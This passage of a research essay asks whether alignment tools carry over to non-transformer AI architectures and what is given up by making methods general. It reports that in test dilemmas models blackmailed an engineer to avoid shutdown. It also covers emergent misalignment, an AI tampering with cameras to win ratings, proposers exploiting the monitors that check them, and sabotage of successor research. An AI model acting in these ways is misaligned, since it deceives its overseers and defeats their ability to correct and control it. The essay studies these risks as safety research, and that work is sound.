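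A sparse autoencoder method can also work on a new architecture and still fail on a larger model of the same family. Some recurrent models store each token by adding a small matrix to their memory. An ordinary autoencoder produces vectors, which can't directly replace a matrix. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) redesigned the features as matrices of the right shape, each the product of two vectors. In a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, Young replaced the model's own memory update with the learned feature. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, this changed the model's final predictions less than deleting the update did. The figure for a Mamba-2 model was 88.1%. But the same method did no better than chance in a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters.

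Circuits are harder to carry over. *Towards Universality* found that Mamba has a counterpart of the transformer's induction circuit, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. But Mamba often stores a token's information one position late, so a researcher who looked in the usual place would miss it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each input to a few of many subnetworks. Researchers often test a circuit by replacing one activation and watching the output. In these models the replacement may also change which subnetworks run later, and the effect of that change is hard to separate from the effect of the activation itself.

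### Diffusion models

A diffusion language model works on all parts of a text at once, so a method that assumes left-to-right writing has to change. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary language models of similar size. They describe extending the method to diffusion models as "not plug-and-play". They had to decide whether to train on the blank positions or the filled ones, and how to steer a model that revises its text repeatedly.

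The steering method worked well on Dream once the researchers had adapted it. They scored it on a scale that combines the strength of the intended effect with the fluency of the text. In the deepest layer they tested, steering scored up to 0.38 on Dream and up to −0.02 on Qwen, the matching ordinary model. Qwen did slightly better in one of the middle layers. Dream's advantage may be partly due to the researchers steering it repeatedly, at each of 30 steps.

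Steering equally at every step is also wasteful. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, found that it damages the text, because different properties form at different times. In a small diffusion model called MDLM, half of the topic signal had appeared 2% of the way through writing, while half of the sentiment signal took until 23%. In Dream, everything they measured formed in the last quarter. They divided the process into blocks and gave each block the weight

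weight of block = growth of the property in this block / growth in its busiest block.

Across seven tasks and four models, this schedule balanced control and quality better than constant steering did. It has to be measured again for each model, so transferring the method always takes some extra work.

Safety training needs a larger change to work on diffusion models. An ordinary language model tends to continue as it has begun, so a reply that opens with a refusal usually remains a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that training can therefore take a shortcut, changing only the first few tokens and relying on this tendency for the rest. A diffusion model doesn't have to write the opening tokens first. *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) found that the middle of a reply matters more for safety in these models, and used reinforcement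 learning to align the middle with safe refusals. It reports that this protected better against eight kinds of attack on two benchmarks. *A2D* (2025) aims for refusals that work in any writing order and at any step, and describes safety training for diffusion models as largely unexplored.

The goal carried over from ordinary models, as did the general technique of rewarding refusals, but an assumption about where in the reply the training takes effect did not. Few people would have listed that assumption before seeing it fail on another architecture, and other methods may contain similar ones.

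### Models that reason without words

Latent reasoning removes the text that chain-of-thought monitoring reads. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes one common design. An ordinary model turns its last internal state into a token and reads that token back in. A continuous-thought model such as Coconut skips the token:

next input = g(hₜ),

where hₜ is the internal state at step t and g is either a learned function or no change at all. After a set number of these steps the model returns to writing words.

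This also affects training. People can write out good reasoning steps for a model to imitate, but *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) points out that they can't do this for a model that reasons in internal numbers, because no human-readable correct version exists. Methods that rate or correct reasoning steps therefore have no readable steps to work on, while methods that judge only final answers still apply.

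Tools that read activations have a better chance of carrying over to another kind of model. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) used probes to find meaningful directions in continuous thoughts and improved the models' reasoning by adjusting the thoughts along those directions. The largest model had 8 billion parameters.

Intermediate states are easier to read in looped models, which pass their internal state through the same block of layers several times for each token. Every pass ends at the same point in the network, so the model's own output stage can turn the result of each pass into a provisional token without a specially trained lens. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to eight models from four families. In six of them, 76–89% of the tokens in an answer were already final after the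 first pass. Two models tuned for reasoning became worse at predicting the text of a prompt with more passes.

Researchers had previously reported the safety of looped models based only on their final output. But a series of provisional tokens is still far from being a readable plan. Olszowiec and colleagues cite earlier work that looked for a hidden chain of thought in Huginn, one of the eight models, and found no clear one.

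### Do different models learn the same things?

The case for transfer depends largely on the idea that different models come to represent the world in similar ways. If they do, a tool that finds the concept of deception in one model could find a similar representation in another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its main evidence is that as image models and language models grow, they increasingly agree on which things are alike. For instance, an image model might place a photograph of a dog near one of a wolf, and a language model might place their captions close together.

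*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. The close match between Pythia and Mamba also fits the hypothesis. But both models were trained on the same text, which could explain the match equally well.

The strongest criticism is that a similarity score between two models can be high by chance, especially when the models are large and the researcher picks the best-matching pair of layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this by shuffling the items and measuring how far the real score exceeds the shuffled ones. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), overall similarity then largely stopped growing with model size. Larger models still matched each other better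 on which few items are most like a given item, but not on the distances between them.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues in response that the correction itself may have removed the trend, because the trend can disappear when researchers apply the correction to the best score over many layers. The paper therefore treats overall convergence as an open question.

Another objection is that models may represent their input in similar ways but process it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and found the similarity concentrated in the layers that process input, before the model forms an answer. Untrained models were more similar than trained ones, with scores of 0.864 and 0.612 on a scale where 1 is identical. The paper concludes that training makes models less similar,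 and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data. The high score for untrained models also shows that a raw similarity score means little without a baseline.

The training objective may matter too. Zhou and colleagues compared two diffusion models with the same architecture and data but different training objectives. The models' features were nearly unrelated, with a similarity of 0.08. MDLM and the much larger Dream, which differ in architecture but have related objectives, scored 0.23. A future system trained for something other than predicting text could differ more from today's models than Mamba does.

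For most alignment tools, weak convergence would be enough. A probe refitted to a new model needs the concept to be there in some accessible form, but not in the same place. Moving a finished probe or steering vector is much more demanding. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that two models' activations usually have different sizes and different coordinates, so researchers must first fit a map M between them:

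direction in model B = M × direction in model A.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred vectors that change the language of a reply from one size of the Gemma 2 model to another. The vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Since the results were mixed even for an easy task and two closely related models, tools for detecting deceit are unlikely to transfer between unrelated systems without new work.

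### If the first dangerous AI is not a language model

Mamba, the diffusion models and the looped models are all still language models in a broad sense, and they all learn from large amounts of text by gradually adjusting their weights. Nobody has tested whether methods transfer to the more radical alternatives that some researchers expect. Such a system might gain most of its abilities by updating a store of memories after training, or learn to pursue goals before it knows much about the world. It might also be assembled piece by piece by other AIs.

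Suppose the first AI that could seize power is a system like this. If it is at least as capable as current models but not vastly more capable than people, and developers can train it to do particular things, research on language models could still help directly. Testers could reuse behavioural tests, and the software that automates them, almost unchanged. Sparse decomposition might also work, because no system needs all its knowledge for any one task, and a few active parts are easier to follow than thousands.

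Researchers could also repeat their experiments on the new system. They might give it a hidden objective and see whether auditors can find it, or put it in an environment that rewards cheating and see whether it starts to misbehave elsewhere. On this view, the lasting product of alignment research is good questions and experimental designs, and researchers can work out the answers again for each kind of system.

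A model trained on narrowly harmful examples can start to behave badly in unrelated areas, a well-known finding called emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three versions of one Qwen model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. The versions had three important attention heads in common. Restoring the original output of the five most important heads in each version reduced bad behaviour in all three, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance case. This shows convergence within one architecture. There seems to be no such study of state-space or diffusion models, and repeating the experiment on a model without attention heads would require a different search.

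Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training data. Models seemed to recover quickly with a little good training, but most of that effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for reply length. If the same experiment gave a different result on a new architecture, researchers would have to rule out such features of the data before attributing the difference to the architecture.

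Alignment research on language models could also help indirectly. Language models already write code and run experiments, so they may do much of the work of building whatever replaces them. A misaligned model might sabotage that work or pass its own goals to its successor. An aligned model could help with the safety research, and a trusted one could monitor the new system. To help in these ways, a model must not only be free of bad intentions but also try hard on tasks that people can't easily check, and it must not claim success too early. But a language model that works reliably for safety researchers will also work reliably for anyone trying to build the more dangerous system sooner.

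Indirect transfer can work between systems that have nothing in common internally, but only if language models are still strong enough to be useful when the new system arrives. A sudden jump in capability would make indirect transfer much less effective.

The most serious doubt about applying existing methods directly to a new kind of system is that it may generalise differently. A questionnaire that reliably identifies sycophantic language models might not predict the new system's behaviour at all. Bad behaviour that researchers deliberately train into the system might also differ from bad behaviour that develops on its own. The test would still produce a score, so researchers might not notice that it had stopped being informative.

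### Training on reasons

A score can lose its meaning even when the model stays the same. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic. Earlier tests had put models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials, and Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of training it not to.

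Training on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, and in which the model behaved well, reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. With new responses in which the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. Yet training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The method was therefore risky, because developers could get a good test score from a model that had otherwise changed little.

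Training on a different set of examples generalized better. In these examples, a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model had no chance to misbehave itself. About 3 million tokens of advice improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the model trained on advice also had the best overall result in the audit. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. If Claude didn't finally rewrite each response to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

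Kutasov and colleagues had similar success with documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in separate runs the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that such documents can also change what a model learns from later training. Two models that were given the same alignment training adopted different values because they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

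These experiments tested transfer to new situations, not to new architectures. Every model that Kutasov and colleagues trained was a version of Claude, mostly from the small and mid-sized classes, and they say they lack systematic evidence about how the methods scale. Training on reasons probably works because the model has already learned from human writing what an argument or an admirable character is. A diffusion model has learned this too, so the method has a reasonable chance of working on one. A system that learned to act before it learned about people would have much less of this knowledge for the reasons to build on.

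### Which kinds of method have transferred best?

The ranking is based on how much researchers had to change to make each method work on another architecture. It is rough because the experiments used different models and measures.

| Kind of method | Result on other architectures | No experiment found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Behavioural tests | Run almost unchanged on any model that produces text | Whether a score predicts behaviour equally well in each architecture |
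| 2. Probes and steering, refitted to each model | Similar to transformers in Mamba, with somewhat weaker steering; diffusion models need a schedule | Detecting deception that nobody trained in |
| 3. Sparse autoencoders | Work on Mamba's activations; need a new design for recurrent memory and new choices for diffusion | Finding a hidden objective in a model that is not a transformer |
| 4. Refusal training | The goal carries over, but diffusion models need training on different parts of the reply | The same comparison for latent reasoning models |
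| 5. Circuits and methods tied to attention heads | One circuit has a counterpart in Mamba; steering through head-like parts barely works there | The components behind emergent misalignment outside transformers |
| 6. Finished probes and vectors moved through a map | Mixed results even between two sizes of one model | Transfer of a safety tool to an unrelated architecture |
| 7. Reading the chain of thought | Nothing to read when the reasoning stays in internal numbers | – |
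| Unranked: training on reasons | Unknown | Any architecture other than Claude's |

Behavioural tests rank first partly because the ranking is based on effort, not reliability. Running a test on a new model is easy, but checking whether the result still means the same thing is much harder.

The missing experiment on training with reasons looks fairly easy to run. Diffusion models with 7 or 8 billion parameters already exist, and researchers have trained tools on them. Someone could train one copy on the test-like cases and another on the advice, then compare both on the original dilemmas and on a separate audit. If the copy trained on the advice did better again, that would be some evidence that the lesson holds beyond one family of models. However, models this small might handle the dilemmas too poorly for the comparison to be clear.

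## What is lost by requiring a method to work in every scenario?

Researchers might want a method that works on every kind of AI system, because nobody knows which kind the first dangerous AI will be. This requirement has four drawbacks. The method can't exploit details that only some systems have, and researchers learn less about it from experiments. Developers may have to accept a higher safety tax, which is the extra expense or lost performance of making a system safe. The method also usually takes longer to develop.

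### The price of robustness

Optimisation, the mathematics of choosing the best plan, has a name for the cost of giving up structure. In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim called it the price of robustness. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) applies the idea to chemical plants. If engineers design a plant to cope with every scenario on a list, it will generally do worse in the scenario that occurs than a plant designed for that scenario alone. The price is

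performance of the tailored design − performance of the robust design,

with both measured in the scenario the engineers consider normal.

Suppose a building project has ten steps that must follow one another. Each step normally takes 10 days, but any of them might take 15. A builder who plans for the normal case books 100 days. A builder who wants to be safe even if every step runs late has to book 150, so the price of robustness is 50 days. Bertsimas and Sim's approach lets the planner choose a number Γ and protect against at most Γ things going wrong together. Here that means

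days to book = 100 + 5Γ.

If Γ is 3, the builder books 115 days, and the allowance for delays falls to 15 days. This saves 35 days but leaves a small risk that the allowance will be too short. If each step independently has a one-in-ten chance of running late, more than three steps will be late only about 1.3% of the time.

Alignment researchers can't count on the same advantage, because their assumptions tend to fail together. For example, if models switched to reasoning in internal numbers, neither chain-of-thought reading nor training on written reasoning steps would work, much as a strike would delay all ten steps of the building project. Most of what researchers give up to make an alignment method general therefore goes toward protection against a few large changes, and they can give up less only by ruling some of those changes out.

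The steering experiments on diffusion language models give a small measured example of what is lost in exchange for robustness. The schedules that Zhou and colleagues fitted to each model beat constant steering, which needs no fitting.

### Feedback, safety tax and delay

A researcher with a method for current language models can test it today, see how it fails and revise it. If the method is also supposed to work on systems that nobody has built, the same experiment only shows how it works on current models.

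The difference may grow as AI does more of the research. *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research* is most optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, such as mathematical proof. It calls the rest conceptual alignment research, which is harder to evaluate and therefore harder to automate safely. Arguments about unfamiliar future systems are mostly conceptual, but some general work consists of theorems, and people can check a proof without having the system it describes.

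Generality can also raise the safety tax, because developers add protection that their own system may not need. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) discusses a related objection that Daniel Dewey of the funder Open Philanthropy made to the mathematical theory of agents in 2017. One of his examples was AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. It applies to almost any environment, but no computer can run it. Dewey thought that similar theories might be "too taxing to be usefully applied to any practical AI system".

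Rice and Manheim point out that this objection also implies the theory will be irrelevant to any powerful AI that developers build before the theory is ready.

### Planning a drive before choosing the road

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, uses a parable to argue for accepting these losses. Seven friends want to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles, before online maps exist. Alice works on the central question of which main road to take. Another friend plans a route between two towns near the coast, because the second town is closer to Los Angeles. A third finds a petrol station about halfway, also near the coast. Alice then chooses the I-5, an inland highway, which makes both pieces of work useless.

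Two of the helpers do better. One buys snacks, which are useful on any route. The other notices that there are only a couple of easy ways through the mountains north of Los Angeles, the I-5 and the coast. She works out how to reach the hotel from each, so she has an answer ready when Alice decides.

Wentworth concludes that people who work on side problems need general solutions more than people who work on the central problem do. If Alice finds a good main road, the others will look for a new petrol station to suit it rather than ask her to change the road. A side solution that fits only a few of the possible central solutions will most likely be worthless. Wentworth thinks alignment still has an unsolved central problem, so a result about current models is valuable only if it will fit whatever eventually solves that problem.

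Greenblatt disputed the idea that every field has a central problem. He said that medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess advance mostly through small improvements that combine easily, and that the same is true of making current AI more capable. Wentworth replied that such fields have already solved their central problems, so only small improvements are left. He also thought it obvious that a paradigm change would make much current safety work obsolete at some point before superintelligence.

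Greenblatt thought this might happen only after AIs had taken over the research from people. In that case, methods for the current paradigm would need to work only until the handover. He guessed that using these methods carefully and laboriously could reduce the risk from handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25%, and he could imagine being persuaded of a much lower figure. Wentworth considers such a handover unsafe. He worries that AIs will produce research that looks good but won't carry over to the next paradigm, and that people won't be able to tell unless they already understand what carries over. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how long a method has to keep working.

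A mechanical engineer who joined the discussion partly supported each of them. When engineers develop something new, such as a surgical robot, the hardest part is usually working out the requirements, for example which tools it must hold. If those are wrong, even the best design will be wrong. In standardised fields, people know the requirements much better, and progress may come from many small improvements. If this is right, Wentworth's advice suits a young field better than a mature one.

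Another reader said that if Alice had a 65% chance of choosing the I-5, it would be reasonable to plan for that route. Wentworth agreed, provided that people know enough to put 65% on one route. He said the difficult case is a huge range of options that nobody can list. This concession makes the value of generality depend on how much people know. Researchers who work on prosaic alignment can say that known techniques already give them a likely route.

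Some readers thought that insisting on generality can prevent people from solving a problem at all. One compared it to playing a game using only strategies that ignore the opponent's moves. Another pointed out that people often approach hard computational problems by assuming more structure. For example, nobody knows a fast way to decide whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true together, but a computer can decide quickly if each condition mentions at most two variables. Planning for the wrong scenario can also be useful practice, just as choosing hotels in a few random cities probably makes someone better at choosing the hotel they end up needing.

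Another reply was that many people can reasonably work on problems that mostly turn out not to matter, if nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter. Wentworth answered that a lot of research is predictably worthless, and that generality is the main test he knows for recognising it. He also suspected that the reply appeals to people because they want to believe their own research is valuable.

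The test is hard to apply, though. The friend who studied the mountains had a map of all the easy passes, but alignment researchers have no such map of future AI systems, so they can also be wrong about which problems are general. Yudkowsky's goal system for a self-improving machine was meant to cover the hardest case, but it did not fit neural networks.

### Highly reliable agent design

MIRI's mathematical theory of agents, which its supporters came to call highly reliable agent design (HRAD), is one of the most ambitious attempts at a general approach. It includes decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

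Rice and Manheim found that people defended this research for four different reasons, often without saying which one they meant.

- **Incidental utility.** The research helps with some safety problems, though other research may help more. Wei Dai, for example, argued that decision theory could reveal ways in which an AI might fail because its decision procedure is flawed.
- **Deconfusion.** Researchers are too confused about concepts like agency to align advanced AI, and should reduce the confusion first. Supporters compare the present situation to planning a Moon rocket before anyone has invented calculus. This argument does not require a precise theory at the end.
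- **Precise specification.** Researchers can find a theory of rational agents exact enough to build an advanced AI from the ground up, so that its builders understand how it reasons.
- **Prediction.** Researchers can find a theory exact enough to predict roughly how any agent will behave, even an opaque neural network. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for this, but Wentworth had.

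The last two arguments differ in how many systems the theory has to cover. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict AI system x well enough. Precise specification requires

∃x P(x), "there is at least one such system",

while prediction requires

∀x P(x), "every system is like this".

Precise specification is much less general than it sounds. If a theory can explain only one kind of AI, developers have to build that kind, and a leading company would probably have to abandon its existing neural networks. Prediction would work on whatever developers build, but it needs a far more powerful theory.

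Critics objected to each version. Richard Ngo argued that research on machine learning also reduces confusion, so HRAD may not be the best way to reduce it. Rohin Shah doubted that the theory would ever be precise enough. In Rice and Manheim's terms, people can build several further layers of theory on a precise theory, such as physics, but at most one on something imprecise, such as a useful analogy. An imprecise theory of rationality might therefore be interesting but give no reliable guidance about a trained network several layers away. Christiano expected good reasoning to be messy in its details, in which case no elegant theory would describe it.

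Even the modest argument that the theory could be incidentally useful has a problem, because the same theory might help people build more capable AI. Dai gave this as a reason for no longer working on decision theory.

HRAD also competes with more specific research. According to Rice and Manheim, the case for making HRAD the top priority depends on safety research on machine learning being unlikely to succeed. Someone who thinks both have a fair chance of success might still fund some HRAD, but would have less reason to put it first.

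MIRI made this research its focus in 2013. Eleven years later, MIRI (2024) thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy as the new top priority. MIRI had become somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" it.

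A reader of MIRI's announcement (2024) found the decision surprising. A pause provides extra time, and theoretical research of this kind seems a natural way to use it. MIRI's change of course is good evidence that delay is a serious drawback. It is weaker evidence against the theory, because MIRI was pessimistic about the whole alignment field, including methods for current models.

### Looking for a plausible story of failure

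In 2021 Christiano described another way to seek generality. He searches for a training algorithm that avoids "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes an algorithm, then tries to think of any plausible story in which it fails. If he finds one, he changes the algorithm or starts again. He also counts an algorithm as a failure if using it would leave developers unable to compete.

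One of his examples starts with an AI that learns to predict what a set of cameras will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for plans that lead to highly rated ones. In the failure story, the AI finds a plan that tampers with the cameras in a way people can't recognise, so the cameras show pleasant scenes that aren't real.

A possible remedy is iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to help them judge an AI's plan. But the AI may have learned about events off camera through a search far too large for any assistant to repeat. The assistants then can't find out what the AI knows, so nobody can tell when the plan is bad.

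Christiano next considered searching only for models of the world that a person can understand with help. He imagined an AI that predicts everything from the behaviour of atoms. Facts about people would not improve its predictions, so nothing would lead the search to include them. This story was inconsistent, because a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that includes the computer. A less extreme version still seemed possible, so he kept looking for a better algorithm.

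This method gives quick feedback because a researcher can often think of one way an algorithm could fail more easily than measure how it behaves in practice. But the feedback is less objective than experimental results. Christiano admitted that "plausible" has no precise definition, and another researcher might accept a failure story that he rejects. He also expected that a successful algorithm would still need years of practical work.

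The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, acknowledges that this approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". For example, researchers could reject a method that needs few resources because it fails in a case that would never arise in a real network. Christiano defends the approach by arguing that capable networks probably do some things that resemble simple reasoning, so a method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on something more complicated.

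His worst case is also narrower than "every scenario". He wanted an algorithm for machine learning, so he took that broad paradigm as given and was pessimistic mainly about what a network might learn. He put the chance of finding an algorithm that seemed to work at 25–50%. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that there was no big theoretical insight to find and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical work to proceed in parallel.

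### What became of the worst-case programme

ARC now tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal calculations. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the work, ARC hopes this will let developers estimate how often a model will behave catastrophically, even if it has never done so in a test, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

The estimate must not assume that behaviour nobody has seen resembles behaviour people have seen. The account illustrates this with the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, and asks what share of them have an even number of prime factors. Let λ(i) be +1 if the number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. An ordinary survey checks m numbers and estimates the average of λ as

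(1/m) × sum of λ over the numbers checked.

Suppose it checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors. It then estimates 52% for all of them. ARC's kind of estimate starts from the assumption that the two cases are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. It uses

(1/2³⁰) × sum of λ over the numbers checked,

so the same 1,000 results leave it at almost exactly 50%. It counts each checked number only for itself. This caution makes sense for a model that might behave well on every test and badly elsewhere.

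ARC conjectures that for any architecture, some estimator of this kind at least matches ordinary sampling on typical networks. Its researchers have an algorithm that beats sampling for a simple type of network with random weights. Extending it to transformers is a further problem. Training also gives networks structure that random weights lack, and according to the account, ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example of handling such structure.

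A fully general method may also be impossible here. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble any program so thoroughly that reading the code reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, nobody could detect dangerous behaviour by studying them after training. ARC's researchers therefore plan to watch the network throughout training and record each structure as it appears. They have made the problem easier by assuming more, much as the reader who mentioned hard computational problems recommended. But someone who receives only a finished model might not be able to use the method.

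Christiano has since returned to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete. He sees the work as a backup in case existing methods break down before then, which he considers 20–30% likely. He estimates that the work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, and he thinks very few other projects would reduce it as much.

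Christiano also says that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant chance its researchers will know within 6–12 months. Researchers can therefore get useful feedback on a general method if it depends on a precise mathematical claim. Even so, he now thinks the large majority of alignment work should aim at scientific understanding of machine learning, with only a little effort on fundamentally new methods.

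### Robustness to scale

Researchers can ask for less than success in every scenario. Scott Garrabrant, a member of MIRI's former Agent Foundations team, suggested checking how a proposal depends on how capable the AI is. The proposal may assume a particular kind of system, as long as it still works, or at least fails gracefully, when that system becomes stronger or weaker. Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* distinguishes three versions of this robustness.

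Robustness to scaling up means that safety doesn't depend on the AI being too weak to find a way round the rules. If developers restrict an AI so that the easiest way to reach its goal is harmless, a stronger AI may find another way that they never considered. Garrabrant suggests checking for this by imagining that the AI fully maximises whatever it is trying to achieve, and asking whether the result would still be acceptable.

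Robustness to scaling down means safety doesn't depend on the AI being strong enough. An AI might act only in ways it predicts people would approve of. If its predictions are poor and it builds many of them on top of each other, the errors can multiply until it pursues something close to a random goal. Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down More Important Than I Thought* later defended this requirement, which its author had at first undervalued. One reader of Garrabrant's post was less worried, because testers can check that a component is much more capable than it needs to be.

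Robustness to relative scale concerns systems with several parts. If one part proposes plans and another looks for flaws, the proposer may become much stronger than the checker and learn to exploit its weaknesses. This could happen whenever one AI monitors another, whatever the architecture.

The requirement is still demanding. A reader who had studied complex systems warned that properties which seem independent of scale usually hold only within some range. Garrabrant himself accepted that people may have to rely on systems that are not very robust and take care not to push them too far, which requires knowing that range. A method that works only on weak models can be useful, but developers need to know roughly when to stop relying on it, because using it past that point can be dangerous.

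### Which costs are inherent?

A method that must work in every scenario can't do better in any one of them than the best method for that scenario, but it can do equally well. In Wentworth's parable, the snacks were as good on the I-5 as they would have been on the coast road. The loss also depends on how many scenarios people still consider possible, so it should shrink as they learn more and rule some out.

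Feedback is weak mostly because researchers can't yet test the future systems. They can partly make up for this with proofs, as ARC hopes to, but a proof can't show that a future system will satisfy the proof's assumptions.

A general method doesn't necessarily have a high safety tax. AIXI is general and impossible to run, but the penalty that kept InstructGPT close to its earlier behaviour is also fairly general, since it needs only a model that assigns probabilities to its outputs, and it was practical to use. There is no good way to tell whether a method that nobody has found yet will be more like AIXI or more like the penalty.

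The delay depends partly on how much labour is available. Christiano reports that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and ARC is hiring an engineer to automate more of it. Mathematical approaches could benefit most, because people can check the results. But AI that speeds up this research will probably also speed up AI development, leaving less time to finish the research.

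## How likely must a scenario be before it is worth betting on?

A method built for one scenario can be the better choice even if that scenario will probably not occur. How likely the scenario has to be depends on how much the method gains there and how much it loses everywhere else.

### A break-even rule

Suppose developers can pay for either a scenario-specific method or a scenario-agnostic one, and the two cost the same. The scenario has probability p. The specific method succeeds with probability s if the scenario occurs and r if it doesn't, while the agnostic method succeeds with probability g in either case. The specific method's overall chance of success is

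p × s + (1 − p) × r,

and this exceeds g when

p > (g − r) / (s − r).

With illustrative values of 0.6 for s, 0.05 for r and 0.2 for g, the threshold is 0.15/0.55, or about 27%. Developers should then bet on the scenario even if there is a 70% chance that it won't occur, because the specific method is 40 percentage points better than the agnostic one inside the scenario and only 15 points worse outside it.

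| Change from the starting numbers | Threshold for p |
|---|---|
| None (s = 0.6, r = 0.05, g = 0.2) | 27% |
| s rises to 0.9 | 18% |
| s falls to 0.3 | 60% |
| r rises to 0.15 | 11% |
| r falls to 0 | 33% |
| g rises to 0.4 | 64% |
| g falls to 0.1 | 9% |

Near the starting numbers, each extra percentage point on g raises the threshold by 1.8 points, while an extra point on r lowers it by 1.3 and an extra point on s lowers it by 0.5. The threshold therefore depends most on g, which is also the number people know least about, because nobody can test a general method on systems that don't exist yet. Christiano's 10% estimate for ARC's most ambitious goals gives some idea of how low g might be.

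Experiments on transfer give some evidence about r. Once researchers had refitted them, probes worked about as well on Mamba as on a transformer, so r may be fairly high if the only surprise is a change in architecture of that size. For chain-of-thought reading, r is close to zero if models don't reason in words.

A difference in cost has much the same effect as a change in g. If the chance of success is proportional to spending, and the agnostic method costs twice as much, the same budget gives it half the chance of success. In the example, g falls from 0.2 to 0.1, which lowers the threshold to 9%.

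### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

In November 2016, before the transformer existed, Christiano argued that alignment research should probably focus most on prosaic AI, meaning AI built without any new idea about how intelligence works. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that people would build it. He saw no convincing argument against that possibility, and thirty years of experience had shown that learning algorithms with a lot of computation and data could do surprisingly well compared with approaches that require understanding how to think.

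Christiano also thought researchers could start at once. People could already write down a program that might become superhuman with enough computing power and some adjustment, but nobody could write down a comparable alignment proposal. Researchers lacked ideas about alignment, and he didn't expect them to get those ideas from the details of future AI systems.

His other main reason was that the work would matter most if AI came soon. He guessed that an hour of alignment research might be worth ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years, because each extra hour adds less once many people have worked on a problem. AI that arrived early would also be much more likely to be prosaic.

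With the illustrative numbers above, a 10% chance is too low to justify the bet. It becomes worthwhile if success in the prosaic scenario counts for about 3.4 times as much as success elsewhere. Christiano's factor of ten could produce a difference of that size. Say AI arrives early in 70% of the cases where it is prosaic and in 10% of the others. An average hour of work then counts

(0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1) / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 3.8

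times as much in the prosaic scenario. Christiano also expected r to be fairly high, since whatever AI people eventually built would probably use many of the same techniques and raise some of the same problems.

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that nobody could align prosaic AI, which would make s close to zero. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution, because you would have to rule out every possible one. He also thought that if the pessimists were right, it was important to find out early, because people would then know that they couldn't catch up on alignment after building the AI and had to rely on coordination to avoid catastrophe.

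Christiano's forecast has done well so far. The leading systems are still neural networks, and the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes them as competent in programming, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. Christiano was less accurate about training. He expected developers to rely mainly on reinforcement learning, but they now begin with pre-training on human text.

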